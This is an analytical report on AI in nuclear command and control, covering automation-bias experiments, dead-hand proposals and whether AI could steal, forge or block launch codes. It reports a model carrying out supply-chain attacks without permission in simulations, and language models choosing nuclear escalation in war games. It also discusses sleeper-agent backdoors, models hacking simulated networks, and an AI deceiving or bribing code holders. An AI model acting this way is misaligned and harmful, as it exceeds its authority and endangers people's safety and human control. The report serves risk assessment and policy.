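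Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They think a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

These percentages count every change of mind, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so it was often reasonable for them to take advice. When the adviser had been extensively tested, they changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI.

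In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

Those percentages make wrong advice look less persuasive than it was, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's would follow the AI in rounds where it was wrong.

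The cadets' better performance may be due to training, since they study AI and military decision-making, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they have not proved this. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, when people had much more experience of AI. They were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in the practice rounds against the public's 52%. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for that skill. But in the same analysis, people with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, so learning about AI may not explain the cadets' better performance.

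Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the rounds in which the AI disagreed with them, and the public did so in 45.1%. Such distrust could be just as dangerous in a nuclear crisis if officers overruled software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

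A president would have a harder task than the cadets. The researchers measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. A president reading a summary of satellite data usually can't check it that way.

Studies of chatbot users are closer to how a leader might use AI to understand a crisis, though their subjects were not making military decisions. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence for what they already believed. A president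 who suspected an attack might become surer of it after talking to a chatbot, without any new evidence.

### What the models choose

Other experiments test what language models choose when they play the leaders. These experiments are less relevant to whether AI could mislead a president. A model's choices could start a war only if a government let the model give orders or a person took its advice.

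In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models' reasoning was sophisticated but did not reliably lead to restraint. Anthropic's Claude, playing a declining great power, once chose to de-escalate after concluding that its opponent was willing to accept higher risks. Another time it wrote that a declining power "cannot afford to appear weak" and chose an expanded nuclear campaign. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended scenarios and kept losing ground because of it.

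Payne concludes that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, as long as the escalation stays controlled. That condition is easy to meet in a simulation, where nothing is destroyed and the researcher can end the game. Real leaders might lose control of events or fear the consequences far more, so the results are a poor guide to how a war would go.

The simulations are more useful as a warning about AI advice. A leader who consulted such a model might receive a well-argued case for a nuclear strike or an equally well-argued one for backing down, and could not tell from the quality of the argument whether to trust it. The aircraft experiments suggest that people often ignore an AI that disagrees with them, but they did not test whether a president with six minutes to decide would ignore one that confirmed the president's fears.

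## The case for more AI in nuclear command

US nuclear commanders accept that AI can be wrong but still want far more of it in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They want software to sort warning data, route messages, help with planning and predict breakdowns, while the president alone decides whether to launch. A few defence analysts go further and want a machine that could order retaliation by itself. The two positions are easy to confuse because supporters of both point to the shortage of time in a nuclear attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists automated retaliation separately from better communications, warning and advice, and says the implications "vary dramatically".

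### More data than people can read

Major General Ty Neuman, then head of planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a conference in 2025 that the next generation of NC3 would need AI to process its data fast enough. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he warned that if the military ignored AI, "we're going to lose".

General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, wanted to have options ready a couple of minutes after a president asked how to carry out some action, instead of a couple of hours. Faster planning might give the president a smaller strike option than any in the prepared war plans. But nobody could check a plan very thoroughly if software had written it in two minutes and the president had to decide in six.

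In a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI in early warning. She would let it classify missiles and calculate their flight paths so that people have more time to decide what to do. Some of the present delay comes from handling information manually rather than from human judgement. Staff in military operations centres may still type information in or read it out over secure phones, and NC3 systems used floppy disks until 2019.

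Her opponent, Paul Scharre, replied that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train an AI on. He expected it to fail catastrophically in a crisis unlike anything in its training, perhaps after years of accurate peacetime work had led people to trust it. AI has become much better at unfamiliar problems since that debate, so his claim that it cannot adapt is now too strong. His point about data doesn't apply to detecting launches, because missile tests and space launches provide many examples of what a rocket looks like to a satellite. He is still right that some data is missing, since nobody has examples of a government preparing an all-out nuclear attack.

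The Soviet Union tried to automate the harder of these tasks. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly data that confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. According to the paper, VRYAN's biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

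Neuman also wants AI to choose the route a launch order takes from the president to the crews. In a war, an enemy might jam or break into some of the links, and a human operator could not tell quickly enough which were safe. Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment will fail, so technicians can repair it first. These proposals are probably the easiest to defend, because a better radio link or a working generator doesn't give the president a reason to launch.

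### What is already in use

The US military has used automation in nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network processed radar data by computer. By the 1970s, according to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, satellites were automatically recognising the heat of missile launches. These systems did not resemble modern language models. Hays reports that Strategic Command has begun exploring how AI could speed up human decisions, but that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the most critical parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

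| Use | Publicly documented status |
|---|---|
| Recognising missile launches | In service for decades with older automation |
| Tracking missiles with modern AI | The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with it |
| Analysing intelligence, monitoring US airspace | In service, but not specifically for nuclear command |
| Decision support for nuclear commanders | In development, according to Cotton in 2024 |
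| Defending military networks against hackers | In development, but not specifically for nuclear command |
| Predicting faults in NC3 equipment | Proposed |
| Choosing routes for launch orders | Proposed |
| Modelling how a crisis might escalate | Proposed |

The public record may lag behind, since much of NC3 is secret.

### Codes between advice and action

Advocates of more AI in nuclear command all want a person to decide whether to launch. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, thinks AI could be useful for understanding how a crisis might escalate, but insists that responsible governments cannot leave the launch decision to a computer.

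The codes help enforce that limit. Planning software might recommend a strike, but it could not send a valid order without the authentication codes. This barrier works as long as the software that gives advice never holds the codes. Software for warning, planning and maintenance does not need them.

Software that routes messages is a harder case, because every launch order would pass through it, along with the codes that unlock the missiles. The command centre could encrypt the whole message so that only the crews could read it, though the software could still lose or delay it. If the software had to read the order to route it, it would have the codes too.

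Hays suggests that AI might also strengthen authentication, for instance by spotting anomalies in the process. He warns that an enemy might corrupt or mislead software that controlled the arming of weapons. He adds that designers built permissive action links to slow the process down, which fits badly with software built for speed. AI that flagged suspicious orders as an extra check could make a launch safer. But if crews relied on its output instead of comparing the codes themselves, the software could approve orders as well as flag them.

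The officials describe the human role differently. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the president would always decide, but Neuman described the person in the loop as someone who makes sure the transmitted data is "exactly right". A person in that job would catch a garbled message but not a foolish order. TWZ summarises the officials' position as keeping humans "in or at least on the loop", which is a weaker promise than Gebara's.

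### An American dead hand

In 2019 two specialists in nuclear strategy, Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, argued that the United States might need a system that could retaliate automatically. Their article, republished by Air University as *America Needs a Dead Hand*, begins with the shrinking time to respond to an attack, which they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive and land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, but a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Other new cruise missiles are hard to detect, and an enemy might use them to destroy command posts before the main attack.

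They propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. They also consider three alternatives: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, and placing American missiles close to rivals to push them into arms control. They admit that AI has many failures and that every option carries significant risk.

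After heavy criticism, Lowther replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that AI was only one of the four possibilities offered. He added that people are also prone to stress, bias and groupthink, and that layers of safeguards, not perfect individuals, have prevented nuclear mistakes. Petrov's case supports him only in part, because one of the safeguards in that case was Petrov himself, who distrusted the machine.

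*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) gave a fuller design. In peacetime, a new president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the chosen response that best fitted it. In automatic mode, the system would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they disagreed.

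Planning in peacetime is the best part of this proposal. Lowther and McGiffin say presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time during an attack. But a president could prepare just as well with paper plans or in manual mode, which gives a machine no power to launch.

The two men's design would give AI some decision-making authority, although they maintain that it wouldn't, because the president has already made the choices. Suppose the president has approved one response to an attack on missile silos and a much larger one to an attack on cities. If 20 missiles are heading for a silo field near a city, whatever determines which case applies also determines how many people the response will kill.

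### What Perimeter did

The closest real example is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike had killed the Soviet leaders. Accounts differ on how much it could do without people.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the Soviet Perimeter system semi-autonomous in *Delegating Destruction*. Once someone had activated it, the system used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

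Lowther and McGiffin don't mention the officer in the bunker. They say a loss of contact leads to the launch of missiles that transmit authorisation codes to the remaining nuclear forces. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, also describes rockets that would broadcast launch messages if other communications failed, but says the system was "not as ominous as it sounds". These accounts are compatible if the officer launched the rockets, which seems the most likely reading.

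Perimeter probably still exists. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. Neither statement shows whether the improvements reduced the human role.

The United States once had a cruder device of this kind. Lowther and McGiffin write that early B-52 bombers carried a dead man's switch to detonate the bombs below a set altitude if enemy defences incapacitated the crew.

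### Giving a machine the codes

A machine that ordered retaliation would need whatever missile crews accept as proof that an order is genuine. In the American system, it would have to hold the authentication and launch codes or be able to release them. The crews might still turn the keys, but they could not tell that a machine had sent the order.

Changing or splitting the codes would not restore the barrier. The military would have to give the machine each new code, or the system would fail when the president relied on it. If the code were split, the machine would need enough shares to rebuild it. The control that switched the system from manual to automatic would then need at least as much protection as the launch codes have now.

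A threshold scheme could still keep a person in such a system. For example, rebuilding the launch code could take three shares, with a machine holding two and an officer in a bunker holding one, so that neither could launch alone. The machine would release its shares only if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the country's leaders. This would resemble Perimeter as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, except that the code, rather than procedure, would require the officer's participation. It would not satisfy someone who wanted retaliation within a few minutes, and it would fail if the officer were dead, unless other officers held copies of the same share.

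### A threat that nobody can take back

A government might automate its weapons for blackmail as well as retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that an aggressor could use automation to make nuclear blackmail more believable. A threat to attack another nuclear power is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer would carry it out anyway unless it was programmed to take the consequences into account.

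They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows that the first can no longer swerve.

In an experiment to test the idea, British participants were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision to launch. Others read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO's attack, and that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

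In the first survey, of 800 members of the public in 2023, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of accidental nuclear use more than 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

A second survey, of about 1,060 people in 2024, left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. Participants still found the automatic threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

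The researchers then tested 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it, a negligible difference. Yet their support for crossing the red line was about nine percentage points lower, or roughly ten MPs, when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or thought that backing down from an automatic threat would be easier to explain to voters.

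The experiment is decent evidence that automation could influence some decisions, but its participants knew that the system was on. A real enemy might doubt this, because a government could bluff and would be reluctant to prove its claim by revealing a program whose weaknesses the enemy might find. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch.

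They also advise NATO countries not to do it. They warn of malfunctions, hacking, automation bias and escalation. They think a system based on machine learning could be riskier than Perimeter, because people might not understand how it reached its decisions. They mainly recommend that nuclear states strengthen their ability to retaliate after an attack, which would give them less reason to automate.

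### Submarines, false alarms and imitation

The United States already has forces that should survive a first strike. Hays calls submarines the most survivable part of the arsenal, though communicating with them in a war would be difficult. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied to McGiffin and Lowther that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Guests on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* also think the United States does not need an automated chain of command, though they think Russia does.

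Submarines protect the weapons but not the people authorized to order their use. Britain addresses that problem with the prime minister's letters, but Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Such letters would be one way to prepare for an attack that kills every lawful successor to the president without relying on a machine.

Shanahan and *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) both warn that the submarines may also become easier to find. That would make the case for automation much stronger.

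Automatic retaliation would also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm. In the earlier example of one false alarm a year, removing the operators and leaders would raise the annual chance of a mistaken launch from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. Even if the president used automatic mode for only ten days, the chance of a mistaken launch in that time would be about 1 in 3,650, over five times the risk of a whole year with people in place. If the algorithms caught 95% of the errors, as the operators did, the ten-day chance would fall to 1 in 73,000, which is still ten times what it would be if leaders could refuse to launch.

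Supporters could reply that the risk is worth taking if automatic mode prevents real attacks. If each day of a grave crisis carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack, the risk over ten days would be about 1%. A system that deterred even a tenth of those attacks would prevent more nuclear wars than it started, on either estimate of its errors. But the system may add no deterrence if the enemy already expects submarines to retaliate. The British surveys don't settle this, because they tested a threat that people had good reason to doubt, and retaliation for a nuclear attack is much easier to believe.

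Automated trading helped cause the "flash crash" of 2010, in which share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered, but a mistaken nuclear launch would leave no chance to recover.

Rivals might also copy the system. Lowther argues that the United States should move first because Russia and China may make progress in AI, but those governments could use an American dead hand to justify their own. If two rivals both had automatic systems, a false alarm in one could cause a launch that the other would correctly identify as an attack. The advantage in blackmail would shrink too, since an automatic threat works only if the other side can still choose to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend a binding agreement against automated launch, although they accept that checking compliance might be impossible.

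## Could an AI steal, forge or get round the codes?

An AI without the launch codes could try to break the cryptography behind them or steal them from the places that make or store them. It could also deceive or recruit someone who handles them, or tamper with equipment before the military installs it. Nobody seems to have publicly reported an AI doing any of these things to a nuclear system. But AI became much better at hacking and codebreaking during 2026, so even arguments from 2025 may be out of date.

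### Breaking the cryptography

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a much larger number. It is easy to find that 3,599 is 59 × 61, but a 1024-bit RSA key is about 309 digits long. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor keys of that length and forge the digital signatures that depend on them with less computation. Keys that short were already outdated, and Kovacs reported that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

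In a more serious announcement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether any nuclear system uses them.

Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had advised operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The advice covers the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, which presumably include those for nuclear command. But the agency did not say that anyone had broken the encryption on these networks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that national security systems are not allowed to use the methods the NSA told operators to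 remove.

The newer methods also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find a serious flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. The model also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards in late November, and independent cryptographers called the attack impractical.

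Changing keys often does little good if the encryption method is broken. If an attacker can work out any key in a minute, a new key every day protects the system for only one minute a day. The operator has to change the method. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) describes the ability to do this quickly as the real measure of readiness. An internet company can often do it with a software update, but a missile silo might need new equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027. Under a presidential order from June 2026, US government agencies have until 2035.

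Advances in factoring do not weaken one-time codes. The characters on a submarine's sealed card are random, not the product of two primes or of any other calculation, so an AI that could factor any number would still have to guess them.

The guarantee is lost if the military sends the characters over a link protected by breakable encryption. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. Changing the codes regularly is a good defence against this, because a missile code decrypted five years after it was intercepted will have expired four years earlier. Splitting the code helps only if the parts travel separately. If all five parts are sent under the same encryption, anyone who breaks it gets all five, but a part carried by courier stays secret.

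### Stealing codes from a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by letting them attack simulated networks. The hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, imitates a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for Zero Energy was $168.

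The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI has also noted that its earlier simulations had no penalty for setting off an alert. Alerts matter a great deal for launch codes, because the military would replace a code it knew was stolen.

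Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how well the model found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated elite. It solved a smaller share of the medium ones, 30%, so the ratings are only a rough guide to difficulty.

Neither AISI's result nor Google DeepMind's shows that an AI could enter a nuclear system. AISI showed that a model that already has access to part of a company network can take over the rest. An AI outside a nuclear network would first need a route in, and there may not be one. Crews keep some of the codes in safes, not on a network. Google DeepMind's agents attacked an outdated kind of key, and nobody has said that nuclear forces rely on it. But these results make it harder to argue that a network is safe because breaking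 in would take rare human skill.

Cheap AI break-ins also weaken one argument for splitting codes, which is that an attacker has to do more work to steal them. Breaking into the networks of five code holders once took a team of experts five long operations. If each break-in cost $168, all five would cost $840. Networks that hold nuclear codes would surely be much harder to enter, but the attacker's labour may no longer be the main obstacle. The scheme's security would then depend mostly on whether one of the five break-ins set off an alarm and somebody responded in time.

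Rotating the codes would not stop an AI that stayed in the network, just as it did not stop Walker. Operators still need to change the codes after expelling an intruder, because they may never learn which ones the intruder copied.

### Deceiving or recruiting the people who hold them

An AI could offer code holders money, as the Soviets paid John Walker, or pretend to be their superior. Nobody seems to have published a test of either approach on people who guard nuclear codes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, predicts that very advanced AI would be extremely persuasive to an ordinary person, but less so to someone whose own AI adviser could check its arguments. This prediction is speculative and mainly concerns national leaders, whereas a missile officer might have no such adviser.

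An AI could approach many people at once, but that would be hard to keep secret. Suppose it tries to bribe 50 code holders, each of whom has a 2% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of reporting the offer. On average one would agree, but the chance that nobody would report it is only about one in 200. Splitting the code makes this harder, because the AI needs several people to agree before anyone raises the alarm.

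Deception is harder to defend against because people who don't know they've been deceived have nothing to report. Trust in machines may add to the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, notes that people sometimes follow a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. If maintenance software displayed an unusual instruction for handling a code device, two technicians might both follow it. The two-person rule would help more if one of them had to confirm the instruction with someone through a separate channel.

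Frequent rotation could make deception easier. If codes change every day, messages about code changes are routine, so a false one is less likely to stand out than it would if codes changed once a year.

### Tampering before delivery

A supply-chain attack compromises a product before the customer installs it. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence that a model may attempt one without being asked. It does not show that any model could interfere with nuclear equipment, which the military guards closely and often buys from specialised suppliers.

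AI components could have hidden faults. The Federation of American Scientists describes "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave well until a secret trigger makes them do something harmful. Ordinary testing might miss one, because testers would have to reproduce the trigger to expose the harmful behavior.

Changing the codes does nothing against equipment that someone has already tampered with, because the operator loads each new code into it. Splitting a code helps if the holders use equipment from different suppliers, but the device that combines their shares will still hold the whole code. Tampering might even make a lock open without a code. The best defence is to inspect the equipment and control who handles it.

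Many devices check a digital signature before accepting new software, to make sure it comes from the manufacturer. An AI that could forge the signature could get these devices to accept harmful software, even without access to the factory. Old equipment may be unable to check newer, stronger signatures.

### Isolation, old machines and keys

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, could disable a nuclear arsenal. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards. The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s technology. The weapons are also "not networked", so nobody can hack them directly.

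This argument is strong for warheads but weaker for missiles in silos. Although a silo is not on the internet, it exchanges signals with its launch centres, and the Air Force can now send it new codes from there. Goldstein and Salib accept that an AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop who had worked in government described much of the military's technology as extremely outdated. Old equipment can help security, because a distant attacker has few ways into a machine that does one job on a private line, and few people outside the military have a copy to practise on. But if somebody finds a flaw, there may be no quick way to repair it. Some of this equipment will be in use for years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the E-6B, an aircraft that relays orders to submarines, first entered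 service in 1989, and the Navy is extending its life until 2038.

Software can't turn the launch keys, so they would stop an AI that had stolen the codes but couldn't get an order to the crew. If the AI sent the crew a convincing order, though, the officers would turn the keys themselves. The keys also wouldn't stop the attack that Blair feared, in which a signal reaches the missiles without going through the crew.

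### What modernisation changes

The United States is replacing much of this equipment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would cost $154 billion over ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Defense wants to use more commercial systems and has discussed integrating nuclear command more closely with conventional command.

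New equipment can have better encryption, and its makers can repair it more easily. But commercial products are available to everyone, so an AI could study a copy for as long as it needed before attacking the one in the nuclear system. Links with conventional forces also give an attacker more places to start. An AI might enter a supply or planning system that nobody had thought of as nuclear, then look for a route into the nuclear system.

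With roughly 250 component systems, some failures are likely even if each system is very secure. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one being compromised that year would be about 22%. Most of these systems hold no launch codes, so a break-in would usually bring an AI no closer to a launch. The risk depends on how well the few that do hold codes are separated from the rest.

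The Federation of American Scientists' workshop suggested using air gaps, which leave no network connection between two systems, to stop AI agents from spreading. Its report also warns that AI may enter nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there, as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI. An air gap can't keep AI out if the software on the protected side already contains it. People also have to carry updates and new codes across the gap, so changing the codes more often means more crossings.

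### What the law requires

US law requires the Department of Defense to assess every year how well NC3 could withstand a cyberattack, under section 499 of Title 10 of the US Code. Since the defence act for 2024, the department must also plan its cyber defences around the threats it actually faces. In the act for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack warning, covering cyberattacks and other dangers. The government endorsed this fail-safe review in its 2022 nuclear policy. A fail-safe review is a systematic search for ways the systems could cause unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons.

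The Congressional Research Service describes these duties but gives no findings from the assessments, most of which are presumably secret. Secrecy is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it means the public can't judge whether the systems are secure, or whether the assessors have tested them against anything like GPT-6.2 Astra. Yearly assessments may also be too infrequent. AISI's April and December results were only eight months apart, so a network that passed in the spring could have faced a far more capable attacker by the winter.

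### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The debate about advanced AI and nuclear deterrence is mostly about using AI to stop launches, not to cause them. A country that could disable its rival's nuclear weapons could threaten a nuclear strike without fear of retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose view Goldstein and Salib discuss, thinks superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Hacking, if it worked, would be a cheaper way to disable them.

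Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They think people often underestimate how much AI could change, but also too easily imagine an AI that can do anything. For example, even a brilliant AI could not make the sound of a submarine's engine travel better through churning seawater.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* more readily assumes enormous advances, but it also doubts that an attacker could cut off a government's orders. It argues that even mass assassinations combined with the loss of the internet would not prevent retaliation, because the president has too many successors and there are too many ways to communicate, including hardened satellites and an airborne command post. More realistically, the attack might delay a decision by minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

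A delay that short would matter much more for missiles in silos than for those on submarines. Half an hour is long enough for Russian missiles to destroy the American silos, but submarines could still retaliate the next day unless the attacker had found them.

An attacker would also have to block nearly every route for sending a launch order. If there were four independent routes and an AI had a 90% chance of blocking each, the order would still get through about 34% of the time. That is far too often for a sane government to risk its cities by attacking. If all four routes relied on the same software, a single flaw could disable them together, which is a good reason not to modernise them all in the same way.

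The published evidence favours the sceptics who doubt that an AI could succeed completely, mainly because the systems are physically separate and varied, which better hacking would not change. Their case is weaker on partial success. An AI that could delay or confuse orders for an hour would not defeat the deterrent, but it could still make a crisis much more dangerous.

### Blocking a genuine order

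Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop raised the possibility that an AI agent could take over and prevent a nuclear launch. That could be dangerous, because a government that lost contact with its missiles during a crisis might think a nuclear attack had begun and hurry to fire whatever weapons it could still reach. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that an enemy attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems would be highly escalatory. The same systems also carry orders to stop, so an AI that blocked them could prolong a nuclear war that both sides were trying to end.

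Blocking an order is easier than forging one, because an attacker can make the codes fail to match without knowing them. Stricter codes can give the attacker more ways to do this. If the codes change daily, an intruder could corrupt any of 365 updates a year. If a lock disables itself after too many wrong attempts, someone with access to it could enter wrong codes on purpose.

Splitting a code can make blocking either easier or harder, depending on how many shares are needed.

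| Arrangement | Holders an attacker must compromise to get the code | Holders an attacker must cut off to block an order |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 |
| Two of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Five of five | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to one more than the number of holders. So with five holders, each extra share a thief must steal means one fewer person a saboteur must cut off. Requiring all five shares protects best against theft but worst against blocking.

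An attacker might only have to change a share, without cutting anyone off. In the earlier example of a threshold scheme, three holders had the shares 1, 6 and 0, and any two could recover the secret, 7. If an AI changed the second holder's share from 6 to 7, the first two holders would calculate a secret of 6, and the weapon would reject it. The first and third would still get the right answer, but nobody would know at first which pair to believe. Cryptographers have designed schemes that detect a false share, and any launch system that split its codes would need one.

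Governments that fear blocking could also make their weapons easier to launch. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country afraid of losing its deterrent might give launch authority to more people, or build a system that fires automatically unless it regularly receives a coded message telling it not to. Normally nothing launches without a coded message, but this system would launch if the messages stopped arriving. An AI could then start a nuclear war by cutting the link, without stealing or forging any code.

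## Can a rule of human authorisation be written and checked?

A government could rule out automatic launch systems by promising that a person will authorise every nuclear strike. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of this promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They are India, Pakistan and the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The association lists no such promise from Israel or North Korea.

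The promises differ in wording, so some would let a government hand over much more to AI than others would. The association also reports that the states have not agreed on definitions and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

### Deciding, informing and executing

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This is the broadest wording, because it covers the information leaders receive, their decisions and the steps that carry those decisions out. Two months later the United States applied the same principle to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

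In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed something narrower, the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under that wording, software could write the president's intelligence summary and recommend a strike. If the president agreed, software could also send the order to missiles without crews.

The Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use. The association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, which required human involvement in "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The new text leaves out that phrase, so having one person somewhere between the sensors and the president might be enough to satisfy it. The omission may just be careless drafting.

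Russia told the 2026 NPT review conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", in an unofficial translation. But in December 2024 it had objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. This position suits Russia, which probably still has Perimeter, but it is right that the terms are undefined.

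A Chinese white paper from November 2025 calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. Responsibility alone would be a weak safeguard, because a general could be held responsible for a launch that software had ordered. Human control is a stronger requirement, but China has not said which systems are relevant.

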